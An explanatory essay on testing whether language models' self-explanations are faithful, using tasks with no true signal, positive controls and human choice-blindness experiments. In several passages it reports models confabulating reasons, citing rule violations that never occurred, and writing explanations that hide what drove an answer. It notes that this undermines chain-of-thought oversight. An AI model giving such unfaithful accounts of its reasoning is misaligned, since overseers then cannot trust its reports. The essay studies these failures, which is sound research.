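# Testing whether a model's explanations are faithful, using tasks where the true signal is zero

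## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer, written before or after the answer. Models nearly always give reasons when asked. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how to make automated decisions understandable, disagree about how far self-explanations describe what happened inside the model. One way to test them is to give the model a task in which no good reason exists.

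Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of twelve customer emails, marking the email A for heads and B for tails. The researcher shows the marked emails to a model and asks it to mark a thirteenth and give its reason. The model answers A, explaining that the A emails mention a deadline while the B emails do not. This rule may fit ten of the twelve by luck, because emails have many features and one of them will often match most of the flips, but it cannot help predict the thirteenth flip.

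The emails are an illustration, but real models have done much the same with numbers. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in series such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, which came from a random number generator. On the 100 fully random series, an average of only 27% of the replies were acceptable, meaning that they gave a rule that fitted or said the series was random. This was partly because the request presupposed a regularity. When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, the figure rose to 78%. Other models have done better. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) predicted that three models would invent rules for integer sequences in which a mechanical rule-finder had found none, but the models hedged appropriately instead.

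The deadline rule is false about the emails, because only the coin decided their marks. It may also misstate why the model answered A, which might have been because the last three examples were A. Deleting the deadline from the thirteenth email would help show whether the deadline mattered. If the model then switches to B, the deadline probably did drive its answer, so the explanation is probably faithful even though the prediction is no better than chance.

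### Answer and explanation as one text

A language model writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to follow the text so far. It produces both its answer and its explanation this way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) represents the output as a single string containing an answer *y* and an explanation *ε*. The explanation is called post-hoc if it comes after the answer (*y*, *ε*), and a chain of thought if it is reasoning written before the answer (*ε*, *y*). The model does not copy its explanation from a log of its own computation in either case.

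Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer determines which can influence the other. A post-hoc explanation comes too late to influence the answer, but the answer shapes the explanation, because a model that has just written A tends to continue with reasons for A. With a chain of thought, the model predicts its answer from the reasoning, so a change in the reasoning can change the answer, though it may not. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which reasoning written first still misrepresented what drove the answer.

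Researchers disagree about how much a model could report about its own workings, even in principle. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that real introspection is unlikely because the process that generates the explanation has no access to how the prediction was made. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) presents evidence on the other side. Mayne and colleagues gave the self-explanations of 18 models to other models, which then had to predict the first models' answers to related questions. The explanations cut the predictors' error rate by between 11% and 37%, and they helped more than explanations that a different model had written for the same answer. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations are uninformative, but they don't establish introspection, because a model may have learned facts about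 itself during training, as Mayne and colleagues note in a summary of the work.

### Faithful, grounded and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly names what caused the answer. Suppose a driver takes the coast road because a sign warned of a jam on the motorway. If the driver gives the sign as the reason, the explanation is faithful, even if the sign was out of date. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the wording that most later work repeats: a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model gives different answers about heart disease for two patients who differ only in age. Age must have affected the answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

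*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention a factor if, and only if, inserting that factor changes the decision. The "only if" is needed because, as Siegel and colleagues observe, an explanation that repeated the whole input word for word would never omit a cause but would tell the reader nothing.

An explanation is grounded if the evidence it cites bears on the correct answer. A plumber who says a valve is leaking and points to the water dripping from it has given a grounded explanation, regardless of how the plumber first came to suspect the valve. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing groundedness with faithfulness, since a sound argument for the right answer exists independently of how any particular model decides.

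An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it doesn't depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. For example, an estate agent might persuade a buyer to choose a flat by saying that a new station will push up prices in the street, but the railway may never build the station, and the agent may be recommending the flat for the commission. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary persuades a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

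One example from Siegel and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful without being a good argument. A Llama 2 model (from an open model family that Meta released in 2023) was given a text saying that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to judge the claim that the horses were scrawny. It answered that the text neither supported nor contradicted the claim. The researchers then inserted one word, describing the horses as "joyous". The model now answered that the text contradicted the claim, and explained: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." Since nothing else had changed, the explanation correctly identifies the cause of the switch, but it is a bad argument because a thin horse can be joyous.

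Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information because it approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### Describing a decision and causing it

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, as the result of a long division depends on the digits in the working. A post-hoc explanation can have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness, because the model writes it after reaching the answer.

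Researchers usually test causal dependence by editing or removing steps in a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Siegel and colleagues give two reasons why this test is not enough. First, capable models can solve many tasks without writing out any reasoning, so the answer may stay the same when the reasoning is changed, even if the original reasoning described the decision well. Second, the text can influence the answer and still mislead readers if the model uses words in ways that people do not. Mayne and colleagues expect the first problem to grow as models do more of their reasoning internally before writing.

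### Confabulation, rationalisation, lying and error

A confabulation is a false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive. A rationalisation is a set of reasons constructed to fit an answer that was reached in another way. Those reasons can be good ones. For example, a manager might hire a friend out of friendship and afterwards list the friend's real and relevant qualifications. The list is grounded and plausible, but it isn't why the friend got the job. The manager has confabulated if they sincerely believe it is, and lied if they know it isn't.

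Lying requires a belief that the statement is false and an intention to mislead, and both are hard to establish for a model. Ishikawa and colleagues come close to arguing that a model lied. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, both to describe the number series and to grade the descriptions, and as grader it accepted only 52 of its own 100 replies on the random series. They take this to mean that o3 proposed patterns it could recognise as wrong. But the grading prompt stated how each series had been generated and the original prompt did not, so o3 had information as grader that it lacked when it wrote the descriptions. Confabulation is the safer term here, because it doesn't require a hidden belief.

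An ordinary factual error, such as placing Canberra in New Zealand, is a false claim about the world and makes no claim about anyone's reasons. An invented pattern is also an error about the world, though a less obvious one. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) distinguish invented patterns from hallucination, the usual name for a model's false or fabricated statements, because every individual statement may be accurate while the relationship drawn between them is not. In one of their tasks, the reader sees 18 good and 8 bad deeds by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad deeds by members of another. A reader who concludes that the first community behaves better is wrong because the proportions are the same, even though the reader understood every sentence correctly. The deadline rule for the coin-flipped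 emails is the same kind of error. It becomes a confabulation only if the model presents the rule as the basis of its answer when the actual basis was something else.

### Who relies on these reasons

These distinctions matter partly because people rely on self-explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would be weighing considerations that played no part in the prediction. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) notes that in medicine, self-explanations can influence even experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues reviewed studies with human readers and report that people often find the explanations persuasive when the prediction is wrong,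 which makes the error harder to catch. They still consider self-explanations useful for auditing automated decisions, provided that someone verifies them.

Safety teams also need explanations to be faithful. Siegel and colleagues propose scanning explanations for signs of racial bias, deception or power-seeking, and several oversight methods similarly depend on reading a model's chain of thought. Such a scan can detect only what appears in the text. Mayne and colleagues warn that if the text systematically leaves out the model's real reasons, this oversight gives only an illusion of transparency.

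### Why reading the explanation cannot settle the matter

A careful reader can often tell whether an explanation is grounded by checking its evidence, but can't judge its faithfulness that way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

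Fluent self-criticism is not a reliable sign of a faithful explanation either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed writers' ages, learned the correct ages and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 criticised its own reasoning most often, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. When it judged texts blind in separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

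Researchers have no direct record of a model's decision to compare with its explanation, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as resting on different assumptions and giving different results. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most of them measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. The answer and the explanation could agree and still come from different internal processes. Siegel and colleagues reply that when an edit to the input changes the answer, the experimenter does learn something about how the model decides.

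The value of a convincing explanation as evidence depends on how often one would appear even if the claim were false. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) express this as a ratio, the probability of a convincing output when the claim is true divided by the probability when it is false. Suppose a model writes a persuasive rule for 95% of data sets that contain a rule and for 90% of those that do not. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a persuasive rule is almost no evidence that the data contain one. If the model wrote a persuasive rule for only 5% of the data sets without one, the ratio would be 19. Researchers have to measure how often the model writes a persuasive rule when none exists, because reading more explanations, or more polished ones, does not reveal that rate.

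A null task tests whether an explanation is faithful by giving the model information unrelated to the correct answer, as with the coin-flipped emails. Any reason that cites a pattern in that information is therefore ungrounded, and nobody has to judge how plausible it sounds. A null task can also be built around something else that is absent, such as evidence the model never received or a choice it never made. Each null task needs a positive control, which is a matched task with a real, known signal. Otherwise a model that never reports a pattern, even an obvious one, would get full marks.

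Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, ran a positive control and tests with no true signal in one experiment. Five language models read the logs of a simple board game and chose which safety checks to add for the program playing it. One of the checks blocked a kind of illegal move that the game could not produce. For the positive control, the researchers planted that move in the logs by hand, and the models switched the check on in 60 of 60 runs. On featureless logs of legal play, they switched it on in 0 of 60. This zero is informative because the positive control had shown that the models could use the check. On logs that were equally legal but happened to contain a repeated square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not occurred. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of those 15 runs.

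A positive control can also show how strong a signal must be for a method to detect it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests an automated search for the kinds of question on which a language model fails. The null condition shuffles the model's errors among the questions, so any association the search reports is false. The positive control uses simulations that contain a real association of known size. To confirm that association about 80% of the time, the search needed a difference in error rates of 36 or 37 percentage points in two of the three set-ups, and 46 or 47 in the third. A difference of ten points could therefore easily exist when the search reports nothing.

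## What a task without signal can and cannot prove

### What independence rules out

In the coin-flip task, call everything the model sees X, the correct mark of the thirteenth email Y, and the model's answer A. X includes the twelve marked emails as well as the unmarked one. The task is null because X and Y are statistically independent, which means that the probability of each mark stays the same whatever the emails contain:

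P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y)

The model sees only X, so A is also independent of Y. Over many such tasks the model will be right about half the time, whether it follows the deadline rule, copies the last mark or picks at random. If the coin gave one mark 70% of the time, a model could score 70% by always choosing that mark, so the right comparison is with the best constant guess.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, to distinguish three states of the available evidence. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 language models. With randomly shuffled labels, average accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing.

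The more features the emails have, the more likely it is that some rule will fit the marked emails by luck. Any single yes-or-no feature has about a 4% chance of matching at least ten of twelve coin flips, if "deadline means A" and "deadline means B" both count as rules. If the emails varied in 100 unrelated features, the chance that at least one would fit this well would be about 98%.

When X and Y are independent, any claim that X is evidence for Y is ungrounded. But independence doesn't show how the model got from X to its answer A, so it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to use the correct labels in faithfulness tests at all, because wrong predictions need explaining just as right ones do.

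### The four combinations

An explanation can be grounded or ungrounded, and faithful or unfaithful, in any combination. In the examples below, a model predicts that a share price will rise. In these examples, a run of past rises carries no information about the next move, which is nearly true of real prices.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model reads that a buyer has agreed to pay well above the current price. It predicts a rise for that reason and says so. | The model predicts a rise because the share rose for five days, and says so. |
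| Unfaithful | The model cites the buyer's offer, but it predicts a rise for every famous company. | The model cites the five-day rise, but it predicts a rise for every famous company. |

A null task leaves only the ungrounded column. The two explanations in that column may use identical words, and both models score at chance. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run a further test, such as changing the last five prices while keeping the company's name. A null task also can't expose a model that gives a good argument it did not use, because the task has no good arguments to give.

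Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which a person acts. In one of its examples, a sugar tax would reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she defended the tax by saying it would reduce obesity, her explanation would be grounded but unfaithful.

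Sometimes the two standards require different explanations of the same prediction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two methods of calculating Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. One method credits only the features the model uses, while the other also credits features correlated with them. When they trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, only the second method assigned that index any importance.

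Each way was better for one purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model used, and changing the features that the first way ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more. The second way did better in a genetics task, where the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and it recovered more of the 40. This is more useful to a biologist, who wants to know about the genes and may not care how a particular model works.

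Good performance does not show which combination is present. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on compiler optimisation, where the causes of success are hard to observe, and on tuning the settings of machine-learning models, where they are easier to observe. In the compiler task, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the tuning task, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both. The 61-point difference between these results has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 33 to 91, and comes from only two domains. Chacón Sartori concludes that coherence and grounding are not enough for understanding, and that the action must also rest on the explanation.

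### Where the zero lies

In random-label tasks, the input has no relationship to the correct answer, and in markets it has almost none. A researcher can therefore conclude that a claimed predictive pattern is false, but not that the model has misreported its reasons.

One way to break the link between the cited reason and the choice is to offer identical options. In a well-known experiment, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and praised the quality of the pair they picked. No real difference between the pairs can have caused the choice, so an explanation that cites one is wrong about both the stockings and the cause. However, a shopper may have felt a difference that wasn't there and chosen because of that feeling, in which case the report of the feeling would be faithful.

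In the choice-swap test, the experimenter tells a person or model that they chose the option they had rejected, and asks why. Any reasons they give cannot have caused that choice, because they never made it. The result shows that they can produce reasons without consulting any real cause, but not that their ordinary explanations arise in the same way. A model may also be going along with the experimenter's false statement, so the test needs to give it a chance to dispute the statement.

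Changing the order of the options is a weaker version of the same idea. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests AI judges, models that compare other models' responses. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. The responses had not changed, so their quality alone cannot explain both verdicts when a judge switches. Some switches may be random variation, which researchers can measure by repeating a comparison in the same order. If a judge cites the quality of the preferred response to explain both verdicts, at least one explanation is incomplete.

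The signal can also be missing from the input, as when someone asks a model to describe an image that was never attached. Any detail the model claims to see is false, and the researcher doesn't need to know what a correct description would have been. The absent image can't have influenced the answer, so a model that cites it as its reason is being unfaithful. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and let them answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. But a model may have used other information, such as the Latin in an invented species' name. If it said it had guessed from the name, its explanation could be faithful even though the species does not exist.

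### Why a fluent explanation may carry no information

Bayes' rule shows how far Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio should move a reader's beliefs. If, to invent some figures, 95% of explanations read well when a signal exists and 88% when none does, a fluent explanation changes the odds of a signal as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 0.95 / 0.88 ≈ odds beforehand × 1.08

A reader who began with a probability of 50% should move to about 52% after seeing a fluent explanation. A clumsy explanation would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.42, which would lower the probability from 50% to 29%. But clumsy explanations are rare under both conditions. Additional fluent explanations don't help much, because although ten independent ones would roughly double the odds, ten explanations of the same data from the same model are far from independent.

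Real models can come close to this. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) studied 3,019 short answers that Apple's small on-device model (about 3 billion parameters) had given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to pick out the correct answers from 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the classifier ranks the correct one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may not hold for long explanations from a leading model.

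Repeated questioning worked better. When Pandey and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and had the system abstain when the answers disagreed, confident confabulation fell from 75% to 3%. Inconsistency is a useful warning sign of factual errors, but it is less useful for detecting unfaithful explanations, because a model that always picks the first option and always says it chose on quality would be perfectly consistent.

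### What the positive control adds

The likelihood ratio for a model's reports is the rate at which it reports a pattern when one exists, divided by the rate when none exists. A null task measures only the second rate, so a positive control is needed to measure the first. Suppose one model reports a pattern in 6% of tasks with a real pattern and 5% of null tasks, and another does so in 96% and 40%. The second model invents patterns eight times as often, but its reports are better evidence, with a ratio of 2.4 against 1.2, because a real pattern barely raises the first model's reporting rate.

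Laboratory scientists use the same pair of checks. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them resist antibiotics. Some wells on each plate receive no compound, so biofilm should grow there freely. Others receive an antibiotic known to prevent biofilm completely. If biofilm doesn't grow in the untreated wells, its absence from another well doesn't show that the compound there worked. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, the assay may be unable to detect a compound that works.

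The null task and the positive control should differ only in the signal. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule for detecting bias in epidemiology. The negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and must be open to the same sources of bias as the real comparison. Shuffling the marks on real emails meets both conditions, since the texts, instructions and number of examples stay the same. Replacing the emails with strings of random letters also removes the signal, but a model might then decline to name a pattern only because the strings look like nonsense. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result. For self-explanations, that means deciding whether a hedged reply such as "there may be a weak tendency" counts as an invented pattern.

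Results from Apple's on-device model show why a positive control should match the task being tested. Pandey and colleagues gave the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist, and it confidently made up an answer to 69% of them. It refused less than 1% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was able to answer ordinary questions. But it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text. If the researchers had used the summaries as their only positive control, the model would have looked overcautious, even though it was not cautious enough on factual questions.

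Passing both the null task and the positive control doesn't establish that a model's explanations are faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this limit for tools that analyse a network's internals. Null tests can expose a tool that finds structure where none exists, but several incompatible explanations may fit a real network equally well. Self-explanations have a similar problem. If every email marked A mentions a deadline and contains an exclamation mark, a model may sort the emails correctly by their punctuation but say it used the deadlines. It would pass the positive control, and it could pass the null task by saying that it found no pattern.

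### Forced answers

A null task is weaker if the model has to name a pattern. If the prompt requires a rule and the model always complies, it gives one in 100% of null tasks and 100% of positive controls. The ratio of the two rates is then 1, and the presence of a rule is no evidence that the task contains a signal. The content of the rule can still be informative in the positive control, where the researcher can check whether it matches the planted signal. In the null task, the model might invent a rule because it falsely believes there is a pattern or because it is following the instruction, and the researcher cannot tell which.

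People respond to this pressure too. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany for their opinion of several organisations, six of which the researchers had made up. A random half saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question but weren't told they could. About 85% of people without the button gave an opinion on the fictitious "Environmental Court", compared with about 63% of those with it. For the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no clue to its purpose, the figures were 40% and about 7%. So most of the opinions on the foundation depended on whether the button was shown, but most of those on the court did not.

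Scoring can push a model to answer even when the prompt allows it to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests scored by accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. The earlier preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best policy if it always scores 0 and some answer has a chance of scoring 1. On a coin-flipped label, a guess scores half a point on average. A one-point penalty for wrong answers would reduce that average to zero, and any larger penalty would make abstaining the better choice. A model trained to do well on tests without such a penalty has learned to answer even when it doesn't know.

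A test of why a model chose something requires it to choose, but researchers can still let it decline to give a reason. A model that must pick one of two identical options can truthfully say that it picked arbitrarily, so being forced to choose doesn't explain why it would cite a difference in quality instead. The positive control, where a real reason exists, needs to allow the same answer. Otherwise, a drop in invented reasons might only mean that the model calls its choice arbitrary whenever it is allowed to.

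### Predicting, rationalising and explaining

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes three achievements that are easy to confuse. A model predicts decisions if it anticipates what people choose, which researchers can test on choices it has not seen. It generates rationales if it gives coherent and plausible accounts of those choices, which readers can judge. It explains a decision only if there is good evidence that its account reflects what produced or shaped the decision. A system could do the first two by guessing the choice from correlations and then writing a persuasive account of it.

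Wang studies models that explain human decisions and treats faithfulness to the model's own computation as a separate question. A model might report exactly how it predicted that a customer would refuse a gamble and still be wrong about why the customer refused. The same three-way division applies when the decision is the model's own. Accuracy on a positive control shows that the model can use the signal, and a convincing explanation shows that it can write one, but neither shows that the explanation describes how the model used the signal.

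Wang argues that to claim more, researchers must say exactly what the explanation is meant to track and show that it succeeds where a rationalisation would fail. One comparison is with a model that sees the choice first and then writes a reason for it. If its reasons are as plausible and as useful for prediction as the original ones, those qualities cannot distinguish a real explanation from a rationalisation. A null task provides another comparison, because any pattern-based reason the model gives there was produced without a signal.

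Wang considers a model that predicts people's choices between gambles and attributes them to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Correct predictions do not establish loss aversion as the cause, because a general dislike of risk could lead to many of the same choices. A better test would change which outcomes count as losses, or use pairs of gambles for which the two explanations predict different choices. Even success on that test would support only a claim about loss aversion in that kind of task and population.

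Some researchers hold that an accurate prediction with a plausible rationale is enough to count as an explanation. Others point out that people's accounts of their own decisions are also selective and sometimes invented afterwards, so it may be unfair to hold models to a stricter standard. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's accounts at face value either. They treat verbal reports as data whose value depends on how the researcher obtained and checked them.

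## Experiments on people who explain choices they did not make

Much of psychologists' caution about verbal reports goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They began by noting that most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they remembered it, while the same people answer fluently when asked why they like a friend or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people observe their own thinking no better when they give these fluent answers. To test this, they ran experiments in which they controlled a possible influence on people's responses and then asked about it.

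### Identical stockings

In the best known of these experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, and many looked worried by the question.

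Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They were unsure of the cause, but suggested that people who are shopping around tend to hold off from choosing what they see first. They did not count the reasons people gave, and they mention knit, sheerness and weave only as reasons that would seem plausible. Some later retellings add details, such as colour, that the original does not report.

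The result shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which people it influenced, because about a quarter would have picked the pair on the far right anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Those reasons may have been true, and may even have been part of the cause, but they left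 out the word pairs, which the experimenters had varied.

People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a film. The noise did not lower their ratings, but 55% said it had. An out-of-focus picture also made no difference, and only 27% of the students who saw it said it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson describe this result as the only case of reasonably good accuracy they found.

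### Participants and observers

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. The judgment is often right, as when a driver says they stopped because the light was changing, but a passenger could give the same explanation. If people explain themselves this way, they should be no more accurate than an outsider with a general description of the situation.

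Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their opinion of someone.

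For the intelligence rating, participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and observers' reports had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, participants' reports had almost no relationship to the true effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and observers were about equally inaccurate. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not enough to show self-awareness. They proposed that people's reports must also be more accurate than those of observers who have only a general description.

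This standard has held up better than the evidence for it. The correlations compare group averages, so they can't show whether a participant who was unusually strongly affected by the spilled coffee knew it. Critics later reanalysed the experiment, faulted its statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. They recommended studying when people have such access. In 1984, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon also defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other evidence. Nisbett and Wilson themselves had allowed that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision or trained them to observe the decision.

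*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could know that they had compared the stockings and settled on one pair without knowing what had influenced the comparison. Even if people have this kind of self-knowledge, someone who asks "why did you choose that?" usually wants to know about the causes.

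### A card trick with faces

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a test that could catch people giving false reasons. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden extra card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

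Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps analyzed, or 13%, at the time. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and let people who now suspected a trick look through the photographs for swapped faces. Counting the swaps identified this way, participants detected at most 26% of all swaps. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. When the researchers described such a trick to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

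The researchers also collected explanations for three choices they had not swapped, and raters compared the two sets without knowing which was which. The explanations of swapped choices were just as emotional, specific and confident, and participants were no less likely to give a reason. The one clear difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations. However, the explanations averaged only 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise, or about half a dozen words, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

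The content of some explanations shows which face they were about. If a participant chose a blonde woman, was handed the photograph of a dark-haired one and said they had chosen her for her dark hair, that can't have been the original reason. Other participants described the face they had actually picked. One was holding a photograph of a solemn woman but said they had chosen her because she smiled, which was true of the woman they had picked. That explanation may have been faithful to the original choice even though it was false about the photograph in the participant's hand. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either woman.

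### Jam, pensions and politics

A choice between strangers' faces matters little, so researchers looked for choice blindness in more familiar decisions. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers before shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the detection rate did not depend on how motivated the shoppers were. Other researchers have found choice blindness in eyewitness testimony and in judgments by touch. Wu tested it in 2026 on people who compare AI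 answers.

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, used a more complex decision. They asked people in Ireland to build an imaginary pension from three to six funds, and then to explain each fund as it appeared on a screen. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one fund with another. The 98 participants detected 24.5% of replacements when the new fund was similar to the old one. They detected 33.8% when its level of risk was very different, or 50% if one assumes that everyone who noticed a similar replacement would also have noticed a very different one. People who spent longer on their portfolio or knew more about finance were more likely to notice, but people who already had a pension were, surprisingly, less likely to.

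People who fail to notice a swap do not always confabulate. Of the explanations for the 115 unnoticed replacements, about 62% described the fund that the participant had originally chosen. Another 20% cited features that contradicted the original choice. For example, one participant who had chosen American and European bonds praised an Asian fund for the region's "big boom". The remaining 18% were too vague or incoherent to classify, or gave no reason. The raters agreed only moderately on these categories and were told to count unclear cases as non-confabulations, so 20% is a cautious estimate of confabulation. Still, most people who missed the replacement seem to have remembered something real about their choice and attached it to the wrong fund.

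Experimenters have also reversed people's recorded opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier studies of moral and political views in which people accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. In the paper's own first experiment, 140 participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish schools from local to national control. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the agreement scale. Participants could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong, but they corrected only half of the altered ones.

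### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on participants reporting the swap. In a 2006 commentary on Johansson and colleagues' *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Moore and Haggard raised the possibility that participants notice the swap but don't mention it. Participants who do this and then make up reasons are playing along rather than confabulating.

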